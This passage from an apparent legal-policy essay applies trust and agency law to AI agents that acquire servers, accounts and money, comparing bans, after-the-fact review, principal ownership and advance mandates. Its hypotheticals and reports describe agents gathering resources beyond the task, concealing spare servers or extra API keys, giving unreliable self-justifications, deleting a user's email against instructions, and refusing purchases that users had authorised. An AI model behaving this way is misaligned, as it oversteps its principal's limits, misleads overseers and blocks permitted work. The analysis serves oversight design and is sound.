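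The argument is weakest where it assumes that courts would reject four out of five dishonest defences. Langbein relies on courts' experience with advance approval, where they already decide whether conflicted transactions are good for beneficiaries. But trustees who seek advance approval volunteer for scrutiny before the transaction. A trustee who had concealed a deal for ten years would be harder to judge, because memories would have faded and the trustee would have had time to prepare a story.

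### Company directors and powers of attorney

American company law began with the same strict rule as trust law and abandoned it over the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries. A director who wants to do business with the company now discloses the conflict, and the directors without a conflict decide whether the deal is fair to the company. In some states, a director who skips this procedure has to prove the deal was fair if anyone sues. English law stayed stricter about directors' profits, as *Rukhadze* confirmed.

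Langbein treats this as a successful trial of his approach, though he accepts that companies differ from trusts. A board usually has several members who can judge a colleague's deal, while most American trusts have one trustee.

The law on powers of attorney has moved in the same direction. A power of attorney lets one person manage another's property, often after the owner has lost mental capacity. The holder is commonly a spouse or child who expects to inherit, so money spent on the owner's care reduces the holder's inheritance.

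Section 114(d) of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, another model statute for the states, protects holders who act carefully and in the owner's best interest. Under the version in the West Virginia Legislature's *Agent's duties*, they are not liable "solely because" they also benefit or have a conflicting interest. The Vermont Legislature's *Summary of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) explains that the rule exists because many holders are relatives whose conflicts are unavoidable and may not stop them from doing the job well. The section goes further than Langbein's proposal in one respect, because it doesn't require the holder to rebut a presumption of disloyalty.

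Not everyone has accepted the change. The Maine Legislature's *Agent's duties* uses "sole interest" where the West Virginia text uses "best interest", so a holder in Maine seems to need a purer motive to get the same protection. A commentator on JD Supra cites the section as a success for people who want to "water down the fiduciary principle".

States also differ on records. The West Virginia Legislature requires anyone holding a power of attorney to record every receipt, payment and transaction, unless the document excuses them. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Agent's duties; liability; breach of fiduciary duty* (2023), the document can't remove the duty to keep reasonable records. Michigan's approach fits Langbein's argument better, because a court can't judge a transaction on its merits without a record of it.

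### What companies did when they could waive the duty

The corporate opportunities doctrine bars directors and managers from taking a new business prospect for themselves without first offering it to the company. In 2000 Delaware let companies waive this part of the duty of loyalty, and eight other states had followed by 2017. This is some evidence of what principals choose when the law lets them relax a strict rule.

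Rauterberg and Talley (2017), in *Contracting Out of the Fiduciary Duty of Loyalty*, searched US securities filings from 1995 to March 2016 for language about giving up business opportunities. They found 10,682 candidate passages and, with research assistants, coded a random 1,000 by hand, of which 628 disclosed a real waiver. They then trained a classifier on the coded sample and ran it on the whole collection, and it identified 6,859 disclosures from 1,592 issuers, most of them public companies.

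Many of the waivers were broad. In the hand-coded sample, about 36% of disclosures covered all business opportunities, and another 48% covered all except a reserved category. Nearly half applied to officers, which is surprising because officers normally work for the company full time.

Some companies had a good reason to grant waivers. Prosper Marketplace, an early online lender, had four outside directors when it filed a registration statement with US securities regulators in 2007. Three worked in venture capital, and together the four sat on the boards of at least fourteen other companies. Without a waiver, a director who heard of a promising deal could owe it to several companies at once.

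Rauterberg and Talley also measured how share prices moved when a company first disclosed a waiver. They had enough earlier price data for only 81 companies. Depending on the method and the number of days counted, the shares gained between 0.5% and 1.75% more than expected, but most of the estimates were not statistically significant. The sample also left out many newly listed companies, including some that probably needed waivers most. These results provide some evidence that investors did not fear waivers and weaker evidence that they welcomed them.

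Later evidence is less favourable. Fich, Harford and Tran (2023), in *Disloyal Managers and Shareholders' Wealth*, compared public companies before and after nine states passed waiver laws between 2000 and 2016. Research spending and patents fell in the year after a company's state allowed waivers, and they stayed lower. More inventors than usual left, and the most talented tended to join startups. Investors valued an extra dollar of company cash at 7 to 12 cents less than before. Accounting returns worsened at large companies but improved at small ones.

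The two studies measure different things, so they can both be right. Rauterberg and Talley looked at the first few days after particular companies disclosed waivers, while Fich and colleagues followed what happened after the law changed. The damage was smaller where managers owned more of the company or the board had more independent members. This suggests that a looser duty of loyalty works better when someone else monitors the fiduciary or the fiduciary shares in the principal's losses.

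Neither study tests Langbein's remedy directly, because a waiver is permission the company gives in advance, and he wants courts to judge transactions afterwards. But the waivers do show that many principals, or at least the boards acting for them, do not want the strict rule.

### Applying the presumption to an AI agent

Langbein wrote about human trustees, so applying his remedy to AI agents is an inference. If an agent acquired something without clear authority, the acquisition might be treated as illicit unless the agent or its operator showed that the task required it. The agent could supply evidence, but the operator would pay if the defence failed.

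Suppose an agent is reprocessing sales records for a report due at 6 a.m. It runs out of computing quota at 2 a.m., when the administrator is asleep. It rents three servers on the company's cloud account for $40, finishes at 5 a.m. and shuts them down. The report would be late under an acquisition ban. Under the presumption, the operator could point out that the job would otherwise have missed its deadline, that the servers ran nothing else and that the agent gave them up afterwards, and the acquisition would stand. If the agent had left one server running until Friday, the operator would have no defence for the extra days.

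To apply to AI agents, Langbein's test would need one more requirement, that the owner of the resource had agreed to its use. The test is whether the transaction served the beneficiary, and an agent that finishes the job on another team's account may serve its principal very well. Without the added requirement, the operator could defend a theft by showing that it was useful.

Some operators would have a conflict of interest similar to that of a bank that invests trust money in its own mutual funds. If an operator also sells cloud computing, it earns money whenever its agent rents another server from it. The operator would have to justify both the need for the server and the price.

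### When the agent's explanation is unreliable

Langbein's case depends on courts having become much better at finding facts since 1803, and it isn't obvious that people who oversee AI agents can find facts as well. A trustee who lies in court risks a perjury charge, and the other side can produce documents that contradict the lie. An agent faces no such charge and can write a fluent justification for almost any acquisition in a few seconds, so putting the burden of proof on it may achieve little. If its training rewarded explanations that reviewers accepted, its explanations may have become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

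The best reply is that the reviewer should not rely on the story. Langbein faced a similar objection, that his test would force courts to investigate a trustee's motives. He answered that the evidence is mostly objective. A court can check whether the trust needed cash for taxes and hear from the brokers and appraisers who worked on the sale.

A reviewer can do much the same with an AI agent. System logs can show when the quota ran out, which programs ran on the rented servers, and when the agent released those servers. The cloud company's invoice is a separate record that the agent did not write. Unlike a court reviewing a trustee's decision, the reviewer can also rerun the job several times without the extra servers to see whether it finishes by 6 a.m.

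This works only if the agent cannot edit the logs and missing logs count against the operator, as poor accounts count against a trustee. The operator should not be able to opt out of keeping logs, just as holders of a power of attorney in Michigan cannot opt out of keeping records.

Logs are better evidence of what an agent did with a resource than of why it wanted it, so someone has to review the acquisition again when the task ends, not just on the first day. A good outcome can also mislead the reviewer. An agent may rent extra servers to finish sooner when the principal would have been happy to wait. The rental might qualify as a prudent benefit to the principal under Langbein's wording, but it would break a rule that allowed only resources the task needed.

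Whether review is better than a ban also depends on how much reviewers' mistakes cost. Suppose agents make 1,000 unapproved acquisitions, of which 950 are legitimate and save $50 each, and 50 are illicit. Reviewers uphold 90% of the legitimate ones and reject 90% of the illicit ones, and each review costs $20. The 855 legitimate acquisitions that stand save $42,750, and the reviews cost $20,000, which leaves $22,750. If the five illicit acquisitions that get through do less than $4,550 of damage each on average, review is better than a ban that stops all 1,000.

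This calculation assumes that reviewers can reverse the other 45 illicit acquisitions before they do any harm, which is reasonable for a rented server but much less so for a copied password. Langbein expected professional trustees to keep asking courts for approval first, because they want the security of a decree. He thought his defence would mostly help amateurs who did not know they could ask. A careful operator would probably also have its agent ask first when there was time, and use the defence when there was not, as with the server it rented at 2 a.m.

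## The case for letting agents acquire only for their principal

On a third view, an AI agent may obtain whatever its task requires, but everything it obtains belongs to the principal from the start. The agent must record it all and hand it over when the task ends. Finding out who owns a resource is often easier than deciding whether the task really needed it, as someone judging each acquisition on its merits must do.

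An agent that reprocesses sales records could therefore rent servers in the company's name if it entered them in a register and released them afterwards. It could not keep a server or a bank balance for itself. This rule is closer to equity's treatment of the trustee in *Keech* than an acquisition ban is.

### How an agent's gain becomes the principal's property

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for a principal under the principal's control. Like other fiduciaries, an agent must account for any unauthorised profit by paying the principal an equal sum, which makes the agent a debtor. A court can go further and impose a constructive trust, which arises by law without anyone setting it up. The agent then holds legal title to the gain, but the principal is the real owner.

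The difference matters if the agent goes bankrupt. Suppose an agent has taken a secret commission of €10 million, has no other assets and owes €30 million to other people. A principal who is only a creditor shares the €10 million with the other creditors and gets €2.5 million. Under a constructive trust, the principal gets all of it. The principal can also trace the money into whatever the agent bought with it, so if the agent spent it on a building now worth €15 million, the principal can claim the building.

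English judges disagreed for about two hundred years over whether this applied to bribes and secret commissions. The UK Supreme Court settled the question in *FHR European Ventures LLP and others v Cedar Capital Partners LLC* (2014). In December 2004 a group of investors paid €211.5 million for the company that held a long lease on the Monte Carlo Grand Hotel. Cedar negotiated the purchase for them. Three months earlier, the seller had agreed to pay Cedar €10 million if the sale went through, and it did so in January 2005.

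The trial judge found that Cedar had not obtained the investors' informed consent and ordered it to pay them €10 million. But he refused to treat the money as theirs. The Court of Appeal disagreed on that point, and all seven justices of the Supreme Court upheld its decision.

Cedar argued that a bribe differs from other secret profits because the agent could never have obtained it for the principal. The court saw some force in this but rejected it for several reasons. A seller willing to pay the buyer's agent €10 million would quite likely have accepted a lower price, possibly €201.5 million, so the buyer may have paid for the bribe. The principals in *Keech* and *Boardman v Phipps* could not have acquired the lease or the shares either, but the courts still awarded them the property. It would also be odd to treat an agent who took a bribe more leniently than someone as honest as Boardman.

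The most serious objection was that the agent's other creditors, who have done nothing wrong, get less if the principal takes the money first. The court thought this objection had limited force for bribes, because the agent should never have had the money.

The judgment's account of unauthorised acts is its most useful part for AI agents. A principal is entitled to the whole benefit of what an agent does in the course of the agency, even if the agent exceeded its authority. The court compared this to an employer's liability for an employee's wrongs. If the same reasoning applied to software, an agent that rented a server without permission would not gain a server of its own.

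### Riedl and Desai on loyal software

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, apply the duty of loyalty to AI agents. They give the example of a human agent who receives $10,000 to buy 100 widgets, finds them for $9,000 and keeps the difference. The duty of loyalty forbids this because all the benefits of the agent's work belong to the principal. The law enforces the duty with penalties, which don't work on software. Riedl and Desai therefore want developers to train AI agents to be loyal as well as helpful, honest and harmless.

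Desai and Riedl worry less about software that keeps the $1,000 than about the company that runs it. In a later article, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), they imagine a user who asks an agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. One seller offers a model for $350, and another offers the same model for $300. The agent buys the $350 one because its company has a deal with that seller, perhaps for a commission. The user gets a phonograph within budget and may never learn about the cheaper one. Desai and Riedl point to an AI shopping service that receives a 20% commission on sales, which would be $70 on this purchase. By the reasoning in *FHR*, a human buying agent would hold the $70 on trust for the user.

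Human agents must also keep the principal's property separate from their own and account for it. The equivalent for software agents might be a separate account for each customer. If an operator ran a thousand customers' agents from one pooled account, it would be hard to tell whose money paid for a particular server, and hard to enforce a rule that everything an agent acquires belongs to its principal.

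Desai and Riedl use agency law as a list of harms that engineers should design systems to avoid. They do not want courts to treat software as a legal agent. They think a rule against conflicts of interest in purchases may be clear enough for companies to build systems that follow it and to show that they have done so.

### Ohio House Bill 469

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* shows what the ownership view might look like as legislation. Representative Thad Claggett introduced the bill in September 2025, mainly to prevent AI systems from becoming legal persons. Section 1357.05(A) would deny them the legal capacity for "owning, controlling, or holding title to" property of any kind, expressly including financial accounts and digital assets. Part (B) would attribute assets "generated, managed, or otherwise associated with an AI system" to the person responsible for its development,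 deployment or operation.

It is unclear whether "controlling" covers an agent that runs a payment account. Suppose a company gives an agent the login to its bank account and has it pay suppliers' invoices. In ordinary language, the agent controls the account. The bill does not define control, but it defines an AI system's "owner" to include anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates" the system, and "controls" there seems to mean practical authority. If it means the same in part (A), the bill could make the arrangement legally doubtful.

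The narrower reading is more convincing. Part (A) is about what the law recognises AI systems as capable of, and it lists control between ownership and title, which are both legal rights. Part (B) assigns assets that an AI system has "managed" to a person, which makes most sense if AI systems are still allowed to manage them. Section 1357.05 sets no penalty for managing assets, which makes it less likely that part (B) only deals with the results of forbidden management. Another section requires owners to supervise systems whose outputs could affect property, which also implies that such systems will be in use.

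On this reading, the agent can keep paying invoices and the account remains the company's. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), the official summary for legislators, paraphrases part (A) as barring an AI system from being an "owner, controller, or title holder". "Controller" also sounds like a legal status here, but the summary doesn't define it. The bill's section on liability says an AI system cannot bear liability "in its own right", and adding those words to part (A) would remove most of the doubt.

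Part (B) has a different problem. One company may develop a system, another may deploy it and a third may operate it, but the bill does not rank them. Part (B) also leaves out the user, whom the bill names separately when it assigns responsibility for harm. If a shopper's agent buys a phonograph, part (B) could be read as giving it to the software company. Under that reading, the company would also get the $70 commission, whereas *FHR* suggests that a disloyal human agent would hold it for the shopper. A court could avoid this by reading part (B) as settling only that the AI system owns nothing, and letting ordinary contract and agency law decide between the company and the shopper.

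Ohio has not enacted the bill. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists three committee hearings in October and November 2025, where witnesses included a supporter from the Alliance for Secure AI and an opponent from TechNet, a technology industry group. Eight AI bills were in the same committee in November 2026, according to *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline* (Ford, 2026). Both that article and *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported that the state was unlikely to pass major AI rules before the end of the year. If House Bill 469 does not pass before the 2025–2026 legislature ends, someone will have to reintroduce it.

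Other states have gone further. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* lists personhood bans in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024), and a bill that Oklahoma's House passed 94 to 2 in March 2026. An animal rights group has challenged Utah's law in court. Tennessee had also enacted a ban by September 2026, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026).

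According to AI Frontiers, all four enacted laws are broad bans on legal personhood, while the newer bills from Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin explicitly list forbidden things, including owning property. The practical difference is probably small, since something that is not a legal person generally cannot own property anyway. AI systems had no such rights before these laws, so the laws mainly stop judges from granting them. A general ban on personhood also doesn't determine who owns what an agent acquires, which Ohio's part (B) is meant to settle.

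### Would AI systems be safer if they owned property?

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein disagree with the premise that an AI system should own nothing. According to AI Frontiers' summary of their argument, letting advanced AI systems hold property and make contracts could be useful because the law could then hold them accountable. A system with its own goals would need money or computing power to pursue them. If a court could take these away, the system would have a reason to obey the law even if, like the companies that courts fine, it was not conscious.

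An agent with property of its own can be deterred by the threat of losing it. As in the earlier fraud example, if the chance of being caught is one in four, the penalty must be at least four times the gain. An agent that owns nothing can lose only the gain itself. If it also owned three times that amount, a court could take both, and the breach would no longer be profitable. The ownership view gives up this deterrent because it doesn't let the agent own anything.

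But the deterrent gets more dangerous as the potential theft gets larger. At the same odds, deterring a $10 million theft would require the agent to have $30 million of its own, which it could use to do a great deal of harm. AI Frontiers acknowledges that legal rights could help a rogue system accumulate wealth and power, though it adds that a sufficiently powerful one might do so without them. The comparison with companies is also imperfect. As AI Frontiers notes, fines work on companies because the people behind them fear losing money or going to prison.

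Desai and Riedl fear that legal personhood would let companies blame their software. Air Canada has already tried this. In 2022 its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected the argument. If the chatbot had been a legal person with only $50, the customer might have won his case against it and still not recovered most of his money.

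Salib and Goldstein's case is strongest for future systems with stable goals that money would help them achieve. It gives little reason to let an agent own the servers it rents to process sales records, and even AI Frontiers says that today's language models probably should not be legal persons. Their case is still a reason not to make the ownership rule permanent.

AI Frontiers also suggests narrower laws, such as a ban on AI access to bank accounts. That ban would leave the question of personhood open, but it would restrict useful agents much more than House Bill 469 would, because it would stop an agent from paying invoices.

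### Title and control

The ownership view works best for money, because an agent that transfers a bank balance to its principal no longer has it. But an agent can hand over a database password, keep a copy, and use it to read every customer record. A constructive trust would not help, because the principal already owns the database.

Trust law has always separated the benefit of property, which goes to the beneficiary, from title and control, which the trustee holds. An AI agent that runs a company's payroll has neither title to the money nor the benefit of it, but it can still pay the wrong people. Equity deals with the trustee's power by imposing duties on the trustee, who can be sued. An AI agent cannot be sued, so the duties have to fall on whoever operates it.

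Desai and Riedl describe OpenClaw, an agent program that runs on the user's own computer and can carry out any command the user could type. When a security researcher at Meta connected it to her email, it ignored her instructions and deleted messages. She owned the computer and the email account throughout, and the agent acquired nothing.

A company can separate title from control on a larger scale. AI Frontiers points out that the enacted personhood bans do not address whether AI agents could run a corporation, which is a legal person and can own property. House Bill 469 would void any appointment of an AI system as a director or manager. But if a human director approved whatever the agent proposed, the company would comply with that rule while the agent made the decisions.

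Supporters of the ownership view could answer by widening the duty to return things. At the end of a task, the agent or its operator would have to close accounts, give up administrator rights and cancel credentials, as well as hand back money. This is often practical. Many online services require an API key, a code that identifies the account a program is using. Desai and Riedl explain that services typically issue keys to users who have verified their identity, so a principal who holds the account can usually cancel its keys. The principal should get the list of keys from the service, because an agent that created a second key might leave it out of its own register.

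Influence is harder to return than property. Suppose an agent negotiates with a company's suppliers for two years, and the suppliers' staff start acting on its messages without checking them. The company owns every contract, but if the agent asks a supplier to send a shipment to a new address, the supplier will probably do it. The company can tell suppliers to stop dealing with the agent, but there is no asset for a court to transfer to the company.

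The view also does little to stop an agent from taking things from other people. A human agent who has to hand over every secret profit has less reason to seek one. If an AI agent's gains all go to its operator, the operator has more reason to let it acquire things. An agent that finishes a job on $500 of another company's computing power has kept nothing for itself, and its operator has saved $500. *FHR* settles only whether the principal or the agent owns a gain, so the other company could still sue. House Bill 469 would make the owner or user responsible for the harm, but that would help only if someone discovered it. A rule about who owns an agent's gains therefore has to be paired with a separate rule about what the agent may take.

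## The case for permission within limits set in advance

On the fourth view, the principal writes down what the agent may acquire, from whom, how much and until when, before the agent starts work. The agent is still banned from acquiring anything else unless it asks first and the principal agrees.

In trust law, consent or a court's advance approval can already lift a strict rule, though usually for one transaction at a time. An AI agent on a long task might make hundreds of acquisitions, so the permission has to cover whole classes of them, including some the principal never thought about.

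### Authority in agency law

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of American law, calls the permission a principal gives an agent "actual authority". An agent has actual authority for an act if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the agent to do it.

Some of this authority is express and some is implied. Suppose a restaurant owner tells the manager to put on a wedding dinner for eighty people on Saturday. The manager has express authority to run the dinner and implied authority to do what the dinner requires, such as hiring four extra waiters for the evening. Buying a delivery van for the occasion would probably exceed that authority, because no reasonable manager would think the owner wanted one.

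Implied authority lets people delegate work without listing every step. It works for a restaurant owner only if the manager knows how restaurants work and what this owner is like. A principal who delegates to an AI agent may have much less idea how it will fill the gaps in the instructions.

Limits can also fail because other people don't know about them. If the owner has always let the manager order wine, and then privately caps each order at $500, a merchant who hasn't heard of the cap can usually still hold the owner to a $900 order, under what lawyers call apparent authority. A merchant who could read the cap could no longer reasonably believe that the manager was allowed to spend $900.

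*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, explains that the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it. An AI agent therefore has no authority in the legal sense, but engineers can borrow the idea of authority when designing its limits.

### Limits that software can check

One example is the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, which Google launched with dozens of payment and technology companies in September 2025. It relies on mandates, which are records of what a user has authorised. The user signs each one cryptographically, so any later change invalidates the signature. A user who is present signs for the exact goods and price, while one who will be away signs an intent mandate beforehand, with conditions such as a price limit and an expiry time.

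The shopper in the earlier example might authorise the agent to buy one phonograph for up to $450 from any of three named shops by Friday. If the payment system checks these conditions before it releases the money, the agent cannot spend $500, use a fourth shop or buy anything on Saturday. But the disloyal agent that overpaid by $50 would have stayed within every limit, so the agent also needs a duty of loyalty.

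Software can easily check the amount, the supplier and the date, because they appear in the transaction, but purpose is much harder to check. A payment company can see that an agent paid a cloud provider $200, but it cannot see what the servers did. If a mandate allows "computing for the sales report", someone has to compare the servers' logs with the report to check the purpose.

Agents also acquire many things without paying for them, such as access to accounts. The OAuth standard lets an application use part of an account without seeing the user's password. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, supports OAuth, but Genasci Smith and colleagues note that authorisation is optional under the protocol and that developers have applied it unevenly.

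An agent often logs in with the details its user gave it. The bank then cannot tell the agent from the user, so it cannot refuse a request that goes beyond what the user delegated. Genasci Smith and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials for a single task. These would let the bank verify who the user is, which company controls the agent and what the user has authorised the agent to do.

A weaker method is to put the limits in the agent's instructions. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, tried this for a Stanford project on loyal agents. The model's instructions came from a contract setting out its duties and an authorisation file with spending limits, approved vendors, exclusions and preferences. It responded to 40 consumer scenarios, such as a request to buy a television for under $300, and a second model judged that it had behaved properly in 33 of them. In most of the seven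 failures, the model refused a request that its authority covered, in one case a purchase that the user had clearly authorised.

Greenwood tested gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model, which answered in text without operating real accounts. The failure rate is therefore a poor guide to current agents. But the type of failure still matters for this view, because an agent that reads its limits too narrowly will prevent useful work the principal meant to allow.

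### Six tests for the line

A principal who writes a mandate has to decide what should separate task resources from illicit positions. There are at least six possible tests.

If we judge an acquisition by who authorised it, the agent that finished its job on another team's account acted without permission, because its principal had no right to authorise that. This test fails when the authorisation is careless. An administrator might give an agent full rights over the company's cloud account because working out the right permissions would take an hour. If the agent then starts fifty servers it doesn't need, it was still authorised to start all of them. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, agents routinely get far broader access than any single task requires.

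Whether the task needs the resource is closer to what most people care about. An agent that has to summarise three documents does not need a brokerage account, even if someone allowed it to open one. But an agent using another team's account could argue that it needed the account to finish on time. Need also depends on the method. A job may need forty servers if the agent compares every pair of records, but only one if it sorts them first.

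A limit on how much an agent takes would stop it from renting $20,000 of servers for $200 of work. It works badly for access, because an administrator's password costs nothing and may open every record a company holds. It can also be too strict, since a weather service's agent might have good reason to rent 5,000 processors for one night.

A test of how long an agent keeps things would rightly reject a server that the agent rented and left running for days. But it could allow ten minutes with the login to a bank account, which is long enough to empty the account. It could also reject storage that a task requires, since a permanent archive requested by the principal has to outlast the job.

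The principal's ability to revoke a resource matters most when a mistake would be severe. An administrator can cancel extra quota from a control panel, but may have no way to shut down a copy of the agent on a stranger's server. But a rule that only required resources to be revocable would forbid buying a non-refundable $30 report, and would allow a server that the principal could switch off but doesn't know about.

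A disclosure test would catch that server. It would also catch an agent that creates a second API key and leaves it out of its register, whatever the key was for. But an agent that reports "I used the finance team's account" would pass the test even if it had no right to use the account. Disclosure also achieves little if nobody can use it. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that consumers need time, attention and skill to evaluate a disclosure, and an alternative if they dislike the terms.

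### One project with a $5,000 budget

Suppose a housing charity gives an agent $5,000 and the month of June to study how rents have changed in 200 towns. The mandate allows it to buy computing and data from approved suppliers but does not mention people.

The agent makes four acquisitions:

- It rents four servers for $1,200 and gives them up on 20 June, when it has processed the data.
- It opens an account with a property data company for $300 a month. The subscription renews automatically.
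- It hires a freelance statistician for $1,500 to check a sample of the results by hand.
- It reserves two more servers until the end of August for $400, "for later".

It reports the first three in full but puts the spare servers in a general line for computing. The total is $3,400.

| Test | Servers | Data account | Contractor | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the charity authorise it? | Yes | Yes, for June | Unclear | Supplier and price only |
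| Does the task need it? | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| Is the amount within budget? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it end with the task? | Yes | No, it renews | Yes | No |
| Can the charity revoke it? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Did the agent disclose it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not clearly |

The amount test doesn't help here, because the four purchases together leave $1,600 unspent. The spare capacity is the clearest illicit position, yet a payment system that checked only the supplier, category and price would have approved it. If the mandate had required every rental to end by 30 June, software could have blocked the reservation. The agent might argue that studies often overrun and that servers are cheaper when booked in advance. Those could be good reasons for the charity to extend the mandate, but the agent should have asked first.

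The data account starts as a task resource but becomes an illicit position if the agent still has it on 1 July. The agent can prevent this by turning off automatic renewal on the day it subscribes.

Hiring a contractor is the hardest case. A human research manager with the same budget might reasonably believe that paying for a check was part of the job, and so would have implied authority to do it. But the charity may owe the statistician for work already done, and it cannot take back any confidential information the statistician has seen. A contractor can also do things that the agent's own permissions prevent, such as opening an account with a supplier that isn't on the list. The charity would benefit from a separate rule for hiring people, perhaps one that requires approval each time.

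The tests seem to work best if authorisation is the rule and the principal uses the other five tests to set its terms. The charity would state a purpose, cap the amount, set an end date, keep the power to cancel and require a record. Software can enforce most of these terms. Deciding whether the study needs a fifth server still takes judgment, so the charity has to trust the agent or check the purchase afterwards.

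### The wording of existing rules and proposals

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed in Beijing on a statement of red lines for AI. One is that no AI system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". Without the word "unduly", this would come close to an acquisition ban and might cover even the charity's servers. The statement does not define the word, so a reader could interpret it using any of the six tests. The red line on copying is more definite, because it forbids AI systems to copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. A developer can check whether someone approved a copy much more easily than whether a gain in influence was undue.

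OpenAI's rules tie resources more closely to the task. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* requires an agent to stay within an agreed scope of autonomy, which sets the subgoals it may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable, including spending, and when it must stop and ask. The scope must also include a time limit or an equivalent. An agent that needs more resources should ask for them. This is close to the fourth view, and it accompanies the rule against the model accumulating resources as an aim of its own.

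OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Decisions about acquiring resources would then depend heavily on how a model interprets what its principal wanted.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found that the ranking of whose instructions take priority had not fundamentally changed. OpenAI added a passage telling the model not to get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly, so an agent that may not open accounts should not hire a contractor to open one. OpenAI also added a section asking the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown.

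The principle on controlling side effects has moved the other way, from a root-level rule, which users could not override, to a user-level one, which they can. Mowshowitz regrets this, though it may make little practical difference given what users could already permit. The Model Spec also describes only what OpenAI is aiming for. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article in the German trade press, quotes OpenAI's admission that the models it has in use do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

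The Beijing statement and the Model Spec describe how an AI system should behave. A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), would also place duties on companies. Senator Mark Warner announced it in July 2026 (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026). It would let people use an AI agent of their choice on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers.

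The June draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), covers agents that a user has expressly authorised in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". This wording includes the tests of authorisation, disclosure and revocation. Its duty of loyalty forbids an agent to manage a user's accounts or purchases in a way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". This duty is narrower than equity's no-profit rule, which applies even if the principal loses nothing.

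The wording is also slightly odd, because a commission would benefit the company, not the software. But the draft separately forbids conduct that goes against the user's directions or reasonable expectations, which would probably cover the agent that overpaid for the phonograph. The agent must also keep real-time records. It may not pass its authority to another company's agent unless the user has specifically allowed this and can revoke the permission. Unlike principals in equity, users cannot waive these duties.

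The draft addresses these duties to the agent, but it would be enforced against the company. The company would have to take reasonable measures to make its agents comply. A company with a pattern of violations could lose its registration with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, or face fines counted separately for each affected user.

Genasci Smith and colleagues would put the duty of loyalty directly on the companies that develop and deploy agents, partly because an agent has no assets to pay a judgment. Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent, and could not steer users towards their own products in ways that materially harmed those users. They could use the data an agent collected only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. They would also need consent before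 certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial ones. These duties would apply only to what the user had delegated.

A duty on a company and a limit on an agent protect against different things. A spending cap works even if the company is disloyal. The duty of loyalty covers the shopper's lost $50, but only if someone notices and acts. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that private lawsuits would be enough, because users cannot see this kind of steering and usually lose little each time. They also point out that Warner's draft tells a federal standards agency to identify or develop standards for limited, revocable credentials but doesn't require registered companies to use them.

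### Needs that nobody foresaw

Long tasks rarely go to plan. On the tenth day, the charity's agent might find that forty of the towns publish their rents only as scanned pages, so it needs a text-recognition service from a company that isn't on the list. As with human fiduciaries, careful planning can reduce such surprises but cannot eliminate them.

How much time the agent loses depends on how often it has to ask and how quickly someone answers. If it has six unforeseen needs in June and waits eight hours each time, it loses 48 hours, or about 7% of the month. The charity could instead set aside $500 for surprises, let the agent spend up to $100 on each one, and require a report the next morning. If this covered five of the six, the agent would wait only eight hours. The charity would risk at most $500 on unforeseen purchases, as long as the agent used the reserve only for things the charity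 could cancel or afford to lose. The agent would still have to ask a person for an administrator's password.

A reserve would also have covered the $40 of servers an agent rented at 2 a.m. If a rule had allowed up to $50 of temporary computing, nobody would have had to defend the rental afterwards.

The case for limits set in advance is weaker for open-ended tasks. If a company asks an agent to build a new business, neither knows at the start which suppliers, accounts or staff it will need. A mandate broad enough to cover all of them gives little protection, while a narrow one forces the agent to ask for permission constantly. The company could divide the work into stages and write a new mandate for each, much as investors release money to a start-up in instalments. But that takes up more of the company's time, and a competitor that lets its agent acquire resources freely may move faster.

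### Requests that nobody reads

People who face many similar requests tend to approve them without reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. If an administrator gets fifty requests a day and one in 500 is illicit, an illicit request arrives about once every ten working days. In between, the administrator approves 499 harmless ones and could reasonably conclude that reading them is a waste of time.

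Rules that require confirmation can add to the problem. In one of Greenwood's scenarios, the user tells the agent to buy a particular television on Amazon "right now", and the agent passes only if it asks whether to go ahead. There is a legal reason to ask, because under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most American states have adopted, a person who makes a mistake may be able to undo the purchase if the system gave no chance to correct it. But this user has already told the agent to go ahead. Someone who has to confirm purchases ten times a day will probably stop reading the requests and miss the agent's mistakes.

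One reason to grant permission in advance is that it reduces approval fatigue by replacing many small decisions with one larger one. If fixed limits could deal with 45 of the administrator's 50 requests, the administrator could spend ten minutes instead of one on each of the other five without spending more time overall. Genasci Smith and colleagues similarly would require consent for high-stakes actions but not for everything an agent does, since constant requests would undermine the purpose of having an agent.

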